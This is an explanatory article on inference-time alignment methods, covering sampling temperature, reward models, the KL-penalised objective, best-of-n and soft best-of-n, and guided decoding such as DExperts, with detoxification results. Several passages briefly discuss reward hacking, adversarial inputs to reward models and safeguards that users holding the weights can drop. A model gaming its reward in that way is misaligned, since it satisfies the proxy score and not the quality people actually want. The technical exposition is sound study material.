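# Inference-time alignment: sampling, reranking and guided decoding

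## Controlling a model's answers without retraining it

Inference-time alignment is a family of techniques that change what a generative AI model outputs without changing the model itself. A language model such as the one behind a chatbot consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training. Developers usually make a model helpful and safe during training, by collecting human judgements of its answers and adjusting the weights until the favoured kind of answer becomes more likely. Inference-time methods leave the weights alone and act when the finished model produces an answer. They pick among several answers, alter the probabilities from which the model builds an answer, or add instructions to the text that the model receives. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the advocates' main reasons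 for this approach: it avoids the expense of training, it lets a developer switch objectives quickly, and much of it works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot access.

### How a language model produces text

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, it computes a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. A simple program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a special end token appears or the answer reaches a length limit. If x is the prompt and y the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens:

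π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The rule for picking each token lies outside the weights, so it gives the operator some control at inference time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax.

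| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and close to zero, sampling amounts to greedy decoding. Raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. Neither changes the tokens' ranking.

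Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off unlikely tokens instead. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens in the example have a combined probability of 91%, so the program drops the third and draws the others with probabilities of 73% and 27%.

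Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p sampling after finding that beam search and sampling from the full distribution both failed on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation by tracking several candidates at once. Given a prompt about unicorns in the Andes, it ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but that together come up too often. The problem grows with length. If bad tokens hold just 1% of the probability at every step, only about 13% of 200-token passages avoid them. GPT-2 is long out of date, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding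 methods, still count temperature among the most common controls and note that greedy decoding remains in wide use despite its tendency to repeat.

### Scoring answers with a reward model

Temperature and top-p depend only on the model's own probabilities, and a probable answer may still be rude, false or dangerous. To favour good answers a developer needs a separate signal of quality, and the most common one is a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how good people would find the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgements, describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and fit it with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model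 so that its scores r account for the choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. With a one-point lead, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Since the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding ten points to every answer would change none of its predictions, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

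The comparisons are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites early work on such training in which annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and 72% of the time (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). The proxy reward, the score a method uses, can therefore differ from the true reward, the quality it is meant to measure.

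### The objective that training and inference-time methods share

Maximising the score alone would be a mistake even with a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best solution would then put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on a few answers that tie, and the model would lose its variety. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and story generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less diverse. They argue that the spread of answers is worth keeping even for a task such as translation, where people may want only one good output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

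The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from a reference model, written π_ref, which is the model that the developer starts from. KL divergence measures the distance strayed:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all answers y

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when π puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. If π always returns an answer that the reference model gives one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the reference model gives that answer one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most training from human feedback still uses a divergence penalty of this kind.

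Reward and penalty together make up the objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of answers drawn from π, and λ, the reward weight, sets how strongly reward counts against closeness to the reference model. As λ approaches zero, the optimal π approaches the reference model, and as λ grows, the objective approaches pure reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues write β for our 1/λ, while others write β for λ.

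The problem has an exact solution, the reward-weighted distribution:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ r(x, y)), summed over all answers y

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(λ × reward), and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Inserting the formula for π_λ into the objective and rearranging gives

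E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/λ) · log Z(x) − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second can only lower the total, because KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the result requires only this property of KL divergence.

Suppose the reference model can give only three answers to some prompt, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the reward-weighted probabilities are 28%, 38% and 34%. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30 nats, so the objective is 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged would give an objective of 0.50. Always returning the third answer would give a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, for an objective of −0.30.

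The ambiguity in reward scores does no harm here, because adding ten points to every answer's score multiplies each term by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one has the same effect as raising λ, so a value of λ that suits one reward model may be far too strong for another.

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007, and Dymetman remarks that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it. It matters to them because no other distribution achieves more reward for the same KL divergence. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), varying λ traces out the whole curve of best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, and many reinforcement-learning methods for training models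 aim at that same curve. Retraining a model and adjusting only its outputs can therefore target the same distribution.

Neither of them can draw from the distribution directly, because Z(x) has a term for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens each. Producing the answer token by token doesn't avoid the difficulty, because giving the first token its correct probability requires the average of e^(λ × reward) over all the answers that could follow from it, and an ordinary reward model scores only finished answers. Some methods estimate this kind of quantity with a value function, which predicts the reward a partly written answer will end up with.

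Every practical method therefore approximates the target distribution, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. Training searches for the weights whose distribution comes closest to the target, while decoding-time methods keep the old weights and try to produce samples that look as if they came from the target. With either approach, a bad result can come from a target that fails to capture what people want or from a poor approximation to a good target, and a better algorithm fixes only the second problem.

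### Where the approaches part

The simplest approximation is to select among finished answers. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward score. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Guided decoding uses a signal from outside the model to change next-token probabilities while the model is still generating its answer. Its advocates favor intervening this early because they think small deviations accumulate. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) intervenes only at positions where the next token is most uncertain, on the view that this is enough to stop deviations from accumulating. Pan and colleagues note that methods of this kind often need access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial systems.

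Prompting takes fewer resources than either and works on almost any model, since the operator only writes instructions or examples ahead of the user's question. Wang and colleagues object that it takes expertise and that small changes in wording can change performance a lot.

Lambert argues for changing the weights. He writes that many papers after ChatGPT claimed light instruction tuning alone could match training from human feedback, but that later research repeatedly showed developers could not easily do without the fuller training. His evidence concerns lighter kinds of training, so it does not settle how well a good inference-time method would do. He also does not treat the approaches as mutually exclusive, since he lists best-of-n among the ordinary uses of a reward model.

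The disagreement comes down to four matters: reach and cost, errors in the reward model, robustness, and differing preferences.

Critics object that a method which draws its candidates from the reference model can do no better than the best of them, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls fundamental. The formula for π_λ has a similar limit, because an answer with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability however high its reward. In practice, though, Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically ends at a far higher KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-n does. Training is a large cost that the developer pays in advance, while drawing many answers, or running a second model beside the first, adds to the cost of every question.

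Errors in a reward model can affect any method that optimises against it, whether during training or afterwards. The resulting failure is called reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Researchers disagree about whether inference-time methods are safer because they usually stay closer to the reference model, or whether they only run into the same problem a little later.

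Inference-time safeguards are not always robust to people trying to get around them. An operator can add one in an afternoon, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. Trained behaviour is at least copied along with the weights. A safeguard that relies on a reward model also inherits that model's weaknesses. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to produce a wrong score.

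Because people's preferences differ, it matters whose judgement the reward represents. Korbak and colleagues note that most of the early studies recruited annotators only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that these annotators often disagreed with each other and with the researchers. A single trained model resolves such disagreements the same way for all its users. An inference-time method can in principle swap the reward, or change λ, for each person. *EXACT* (2026) uses the same KL-penalised objective to adapt a model's answers to individual users during generation. This still requires finding out what each user wants, and a reward based on a handful of one person's choices is likely to be less reliable than one based on thousands of comparisons.

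## Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n uses only sampled answers and their scores, but its advocates claim that little can improve on it. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, call it "essentially optimal" for win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which its trade-offs matched or beat those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

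The operator sends the same prompt to the reference model n times, with sampling switched on so that the answers differ, and keeps only the answer with the highest reward score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* traces the method's influence to two early examples, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), a paper on answering questions using a web browser. The method remains in use, and Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

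### The distribution that selection produces

Always keeping the highest-scoring answer changes the distribution of answers, and Beirami and colleagues derive the new distribution exactly. Suppose we line up every possible answer to a prompt along a strip of length 1, from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right, and give each answer a length equal to its probability under the reference model. Drawing an answer from that model is then like dropping a pin at a random point on the strip. Best-of-n drops n pins and keeps the one farthest to the right.

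All n pins land to the left of a point t with probability tⁿ. If an answer's stretch runs from a to b, best-of-n returns it whenever the rightmost pin lands between a and b, so

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = bⁿ − aⁿ

Here a is the total probability of the answers that score below y, and b is that total plus the probability of y. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score.

Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which the reference model returns 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. With four draws:

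| Answer | Stretch of the strip | Reference model | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 to 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.3⁴ = 0.008 |
| Middle | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648 |
| Best | 0.9 to 1 | 0.100 | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 |

The worst answer has almost disappeared and the best is 3.4 times as common as before. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.445 nats.

The win rate compares the selected answer with one fresh draw from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. An answer beats everything to its left on the strip and ties with itself, so its win rate is the midpoint of its stretch. The win rates of the three answers are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. The paper lists 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which do not match its definition. Weighting the midpoints by the best-of-4 probabilities gives a win rate of 0.717, compared with 0.5 for the reference model.

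### How far it moves and how often it wins

A real model can usually give so many different answers that each stretch is tiny. Only the position u of the rightmost pin then matters, and its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Selection makes an answer at position u that many times as likely as it was under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

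The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n when u is the highest of n uniform draws.

Beirami and colleagues derive the win rate of best-of-n against the reference model by considering n + 1 answers drawn from that model. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of the first n, and the last answer is its opponent. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

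| Draws (n) | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |

Both figures are upper limits. Several earlier papers, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, used the KL formula as an equality, which Beirami and colleagues proved wrong. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Even if the operator draws so many answers that the good one always comes out, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing and reaches 3.17 nats at n = 64. The win rate in this example never exceeds 75%, because the opponent also gives the good answer half the time. The three-answer example is also below both limits, with a divergence of 0.445 nats against 0.636 and a win rate of 0.717 against 0.8.

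The mistake had worked against best-of-n, because papers that plotted its reward against the formula overstated its divergence. Its real trade-off between reward and divergence was at least as good as the one they reported. The error is small when no single answer is likely. If the most probable answer has probability δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and a δ of one in a million. The error can be larger for questions with one obvious reply. Beirami and colleagues tried a few hand-picked prompts on a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, and for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws.

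The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, and reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 draws. Best-of-n therefore suits modest changes to a model, a limitation that advocates of training emphasize.

### How close it comes to the best possible trade-off

Gui and colleagues compare best-of-n with the reward-weighted distribution, which has the highest average score for a given KL divergence. For this comparison, they replace each answer's raw score with u, its percentile among the reference model's answers. They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons determines only the order of the answers, so percentiles are safer to use than raw scores. An answer's percentile is also its win rate, so maximising average u for a given KL divergence also maximises the win rate.

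With u as the reward, the optimal distribution is proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c takes the part of λ. Dividing by the total gives the density

c · e^(cu) / (e^c − 1)

For best-of-4 the KL divergence is 0.636 nats, and the optimum with the same divergence has c ≈ 4.92. The two distributions multiply the reference model's probabilities by these factors:

| Position of the answer (u) | Best-of-4 | Optimum at the same KL divergence |
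|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| 1 (best) | 4.00 | 4.95 |

Best-of-4 gives slightly less weight than the optimum to the very best answers, and also less to the very worst. These differences nearly cancel out, so the optimum's win rate is about 0.804, against 0.800 for best-of-4. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point, and shrinks to about a hundredth of a point by n = 16.

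This calculation treats scores as continuous, but the result roughly holds in the three-answer example. At 0.445 nats, the optimal distribution returns the answers about 4%, 55% and 41% of the time, compared with 1%, 65% and 34% for best-of-4, but their win rates are close, at 0.724 and 0.717. Two distributions can therefore make the same trade-off almost equally well and still return each answer at noticeably different rates.

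Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about average reward for a much simplified model. They assume that the model draws every token independently and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. As answers get longer, with n growing as e raised to the permitted KL divergence, the average reward of best-of-n approaches the optimal average reward. They also show that if a method stays within the same KL limit and its average reward falls short of the optimum by ε, its KL divergence from the optimal distribution is at most λ·ε.

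Real models do not choose tokens independently, and Yang and colleagues left open whether the result depends on that assumption. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that it does not. They let each token depend on the few before it and the reward depend on neighbouring contexts, and prove that the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the length of the answer, still goes to zero. This is weaker than proving that the divergence itself goes to zero. The number of draws also has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws. The theorem therefore does not explain why best-of-16 works well in practice, and the percentile calculation is a better explanation.

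Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two methods agree exactly. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·e^((n−1) ln u), which is the reward-weighted distribution for a reward of ln u with λ = n − 1. They prove that, for a continuous range of scores, the methods agree exactly only if the scores follow this logarithmic pattern, up to shifting and scaling. Scores on this scale differ much more among bad answers than among good ones: the 1st and 2nd percentiles are as far apart as the 50th and 100th. If there are only d options, all equally likely, the mismatch between the methods shrinks in proportion to 1/d². For best-of-10 and 100 options it is about 0.000016 nats.

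### Counting wins or measuring reward

All of this depends on percentiles, which show that one answer is better than another but not by how much. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) gives an example where the size of the difference matters. The reference model returns three answers 75%, 20% and 5% of the time, with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the rarest answer's reward is five times the next highest. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.239 at a divergence of 0.42 nats. The reward-weighted distribution reaches 0.318 at the same divergence because it gives the rarest answer 34% of the probability, compared with 19% under best-of-4. Verdun and colleagues find that best-of-n doesn't get close to the optimum in this example until n is around 50.

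Theorists have disagreed about which of the two measures matters. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal for average true reward when the reward model is imperfect, and proposed a more complicated alternative. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, respond that developers rarely have a true numerical reward to average, only comparisons between pairs of answers. They therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical answers in the wrong order, and measure success by win rate.

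On those terms, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result from sampling and scoring alone. Their bound on how far it falls short of a better model has two parts. The first is the share of the better model's answers that n draws are unlikely to produce, which shrinks as n grows. The second grows with n times the reward model's error rate, because best-of-n can make any answer, including one with a wrong score, up to n times as likely as before. True reward can therefore fall when n is too large.

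The two results are compatible. The proof of suboptimality relies on rare answers with very high true reward, which barely affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the complicated alternative or needed fewer samples. Win rate seems a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, where one answer is a bit clearer or more polite than another. It is less reassuring where a few answers could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss.

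### Choosing at random among the candidates

Best-of-n also offers only coarse control. The operator can move from two draws to three but has no setting in between, and the reward model's scores are used only to rank the answers. Verdun and colleagues propose soft best-of-n, which also draws n answers but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × reward).

Suppose four candidates score 0, 1, 1 and 2. With λ = 1 their weights are 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4, so the operator returns the top answer 53% of the time, each middle answer 20% and the lowest 7%. At λ = 0 all four are equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the reference model. As λ grows, the operator returns the top answer almost every time, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

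Soft best-of-n approaches the reward-weighted distribution as n increases, and Verdun and colleagues bound how quickly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the target from what the method returns is at most

sinh²(λ/2) / n

where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2. For a divergence of 0.1 nats, 14 draws are enough when λ = 2 and 132 when λ = 4, but the guarantee takes about 55,000 when λ = 10. A high λ concentrates the target on the very best answers, which may not turn up among a few candidates. Verdun and colleagues also show that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general.

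With too few draws, soft best-of-n stays too close to the reference model. In the introduction's three-answer example, where the target at λ = 1 was 28%, 38% and 34%, soft best-of-2 gives 47%, 37% and 16%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.04 nats, against 0.30 for the target. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that, for any n, soft best-of-n diverges from the reference model no more than the reward-weighted distribution with the same λ does. So if an operator has chosen an acceptable λ, a small n won't push the model further from the reference than the target. The divergence of ordinary best-of-n is also limited, but that limit depends only on n.

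*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes another variant, best-of-Poisson (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), which still returns the highest-scoring candidate but draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. Its outputs come close to following the reward-weighted distribution when the rewards are spread evenly, as percentiles are.

### Selecting whole answers or single tokens

Verdun and colleagues use a simplified model to study how much text the operator should generate before choosing. Like the model of Yang and colleagues, it assumes that tokens are independent and that a passage's reward is the sum or average of its tokens' rewards. The reward-weighted distribution for the passage is then the same whether the operator adjusts each token or the passage as a whole, but the two methods need very different numbers of draws to reach it.

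Long passages tend to have similar average rewards per token. Suppose each token's reward lies between 0 and 1. The chance that the average over m tokens exceeds its expected value by at least ε is at most e^(−2mε²), so finding such a passage takes at least on the order of e^(2mε²) draws. For a gain of 0.1, that is about 7 draws for 100 tokens, 55 for 200, and nearly 500 million for 1,000. Choosing token by token avoids this growth. If half of all tokens have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, keeping the better of two candidates at every position raises the expected average from 0.5 to 0.75 at any length.

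Soft best-of-n behaves in the same way. With half the tokens earning 1 and half earning 0, rewards that add up and λ = 1, the general bound of Verdun and colleagues implies that the following numbers of candidates are enough to bring the whole passage within 0.1 nats of the target:

| Length of passage | Candidates per token, choosing token by token | Candidate passages, choosing once at the end |
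|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 22 | 57 |
| 50 tokens | 107 | about 152,000 |
| 100 tokens | 214 | about 2.4 billion |

Choosing token by token means generating 214 × 100, or 21,400, candidate tokens for the 100-token passage. Choosing among finished passages is infeasible. Verdun and colleagues point out that choosing token by token requires a reward after every token, which takes a lot of computation when the reward model is large. They also acknowledge that language models do not draw tokens independently and that real rewards are almost certainly not a sum of per-token rewards. The table is best read as a reason to select in shorter blocks or to predict the reward of unfinished text, as guided decoding does.

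### Stopping at the first answer that is good enough

Best-of-n always generates n answers, even when the first is excellent. An operator can instead set a minimum score and draw answers one at a time until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. It is a form of rejection sampling, although Lambert uses that term for a training method that fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

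If a share w of the reference model's answers reach the threshold, the formulas are simple. The method takes 1/w draws on average, its KL divergence is ln(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. Answers above the threshold keep their relative probabilities and the others disappear. Applying these formulas gives the following comparison with best-of-4:

| Method | Average draws | KL divergence | Win rate |
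|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 nats | 80.0% |
| Threshold, same KL divergence | 1.9 | 0.64 nats | 73.5% |
| Threshold, same average draws | 4 | 1.39 nats | 87.5% |

Best-of-n has a higher win rate than the threshold at a given KL divergence, but a lower one for a given amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues agree and suggest combining the two. The number of draws the threshold needs also varies from one request to the next. If a quarter of answers pass, about one request in 18 needs more than ten draws, and if the model has no good answer to a prompt, sampling could continue until the operator stops it.

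An operator can estimate how far the method has moved the model by counting draws, without seeing any probabilities. Beirami and colleagues prove that if a request takes M draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL divergence on average. If the fifth draw is the first to pass, the estimate from that request is 2.08 nats.

Choosing the threshold is harder than choosing n because reward scores have no absolute meaning. A threshold that a quarter of answers reach on one prompt may be out of reach on another. Sriraman and Block avoid this problem by ranking the answers. Their variant draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores and returns one of those at random. This is very close to using a threshold that a fraction 1/M of answers would pass. With M fixed, drawing more answers makes the threshold more accurate without favouring ever more extreme scores.

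*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses a reward model whose zero point separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. A fixed threshold of zero becomes less reliable as n grows. If the reward model correctly scores 95% of unacceptable answers below zero, and the generator has no acceptable answer to a prompt, one draw scores above zero 5% of the time, but the best of 16 does so 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Raising the threshold with n can keep this chance at 5%. For n = 16, the threshold would be the score that 99.7% of unacceptable answers fall below.

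Sriraman and Block show that the threshold, though it looks wasteful in the KL comparison, is the best possible choice under a different penalty, which applies only to the extent that an answer becomes more than M times as likely as before. KL divergence penalises the average size of the change, so it favours the gradual reweighting of best-of-n over a sharp cut-off. Which penalty suits an operator depends on whether the worry is a general drift in the model's answers or a few answers becoming far more common. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when the operator does not need quality to keep rising with more draws, since their variant performs about as well and M needs tuning just as n does.

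## Steering text with classifiers and small tuned models

Best-of-n acts only on finished answers, while guided decoding steers the model as it writes, often with a signal from a second, usually much smaller model. Advocates claim that the small model can hold the knowledge of how to behave, and that an operator can add this knowledge to a large model at inference time. The approach is attractive because it costs less than retraining the large model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) argued in *DExperts* that most researchers could no longer afford to retrain the largest models. Researchers could instead tune a small guide model on about 650 online comments, in three minutes on one GPU, and noticeably reduce offensive text.

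### Control codes and classifiers

CTRL (Keskar and colleagues, 2019) takes the older approach of building in control during training. Its developers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on texts that each began with a label, called a control code. The operator starts the prompt with one of more than 50 codes, and the model continues in the matching style. CTRL thus learns P(text | attribute) directly. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that CTRL's results are good but object that developers must fix the codes in advance and train a very large model. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) adds that the training data for such models is usually hard to get.

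Dathathri and colleagues proposed the Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, which relies on Bayes' rule:

P(text | attribute) ∝ P(text) · P(attribute | text)

An existing language model supplies the first factor and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier can be a list of words on a topic, or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters that takes as input the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes from the text so far. The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters as the language model.

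Before each new token, the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute. The program computes the gradient of that estimate with respect to the stored hidden states and moves them a small step in the direction that raises it fastest. After three to ten such steps, it recomputes the next-token probabilities and draws a token. Alone, these steps soon lead to unrealistic text that the classifier scores highly, so PPLM also penalises the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token probabilities, and samples from a blend of the two.

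FUDGE (2021) avoids gradients by applying Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next token | text so far) · P(attribute | text so far + next token)

The classifier sees only unfinished text but predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute. Suppose the language model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that the finished text will be polite if the first is chosen and an 80% chance if the second is. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 27% and 73%. The classifier has to score each candidate token separately, which takes a lot of computation with a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

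GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) gets the same kind of estimate from a small language model trained with control codes, such as one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. One pass per code gives the small model's probabilities for every possible next token. If the text so far plus a given token is three times as probable under the non-toxic code as under the toxic one, and the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 75% chance that the resulting text is non-toxic.

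### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts replaces the classifier with two language models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the undesired one. If z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α sets the strength of the change. This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling.

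Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sentence about a man who "grabbed" something after a woman rejected his advance. A model of toxic text gives "her" more weight than "his" as the next word. Suppose the base model's logits are 2.0 for "her" and 1.0 for "his", which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's are −1.0 for "her" and +0.5 for "his", then adding these differences with α = 1 gives logits of 1.0 and 1.5, and the probabilities become 38% and 62%. With α = 2, they become 12% and 88%.

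The subtraction matters because fine-tuning on online comments teaches a model the style of those comments as well as toxicity or politeness. Both small models learn the style, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. Liu and colleagues also apply top-p filtering to the base model before adding the difference, so that the small models cannot bring back very unlikely tokens.

The same arithmetic works with one model and two prompts. PREADD (2023) compares a model's logits with and without an added instruction and adds a multiple of the difference, much as classifier-free guidance does in image generation. ROSE, by Wang and colleagues, uses carefully written reverse prompts as the contrast to make a model safer. These methods don't require tuning a guide, but they can only amplify a distinction that the model already responds to in a prompt.

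### The detoxification experiments

Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to reduce toxicity by following the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier. Liu and colleagues later reran it alongside their own method on GPT-2 Large. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

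| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

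PPLM barely reduced toxicity in this rerun. The expert alone was not much better, so most of DExperts' effect came from the contrast between the two tuned models. Guides built from the smallest GPT-2, about a sixth the size of the model they steered, removed as much toxicity as full-sized ones, but the text was less fluent. The experiment compares DExperts with further training on harmless text, which is much weaker than training on human comparisons.

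Automatic toxicity scores are unreliable, so Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge 960 pairs of continuations, with three raters each. In every comparison, raters chose DExperts as less toxic more often than they chose the alternative, but its lead over unguided GPT-2 was only ten percentage points. They rated the two equally fluent.

Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and adjusting their probabilities reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

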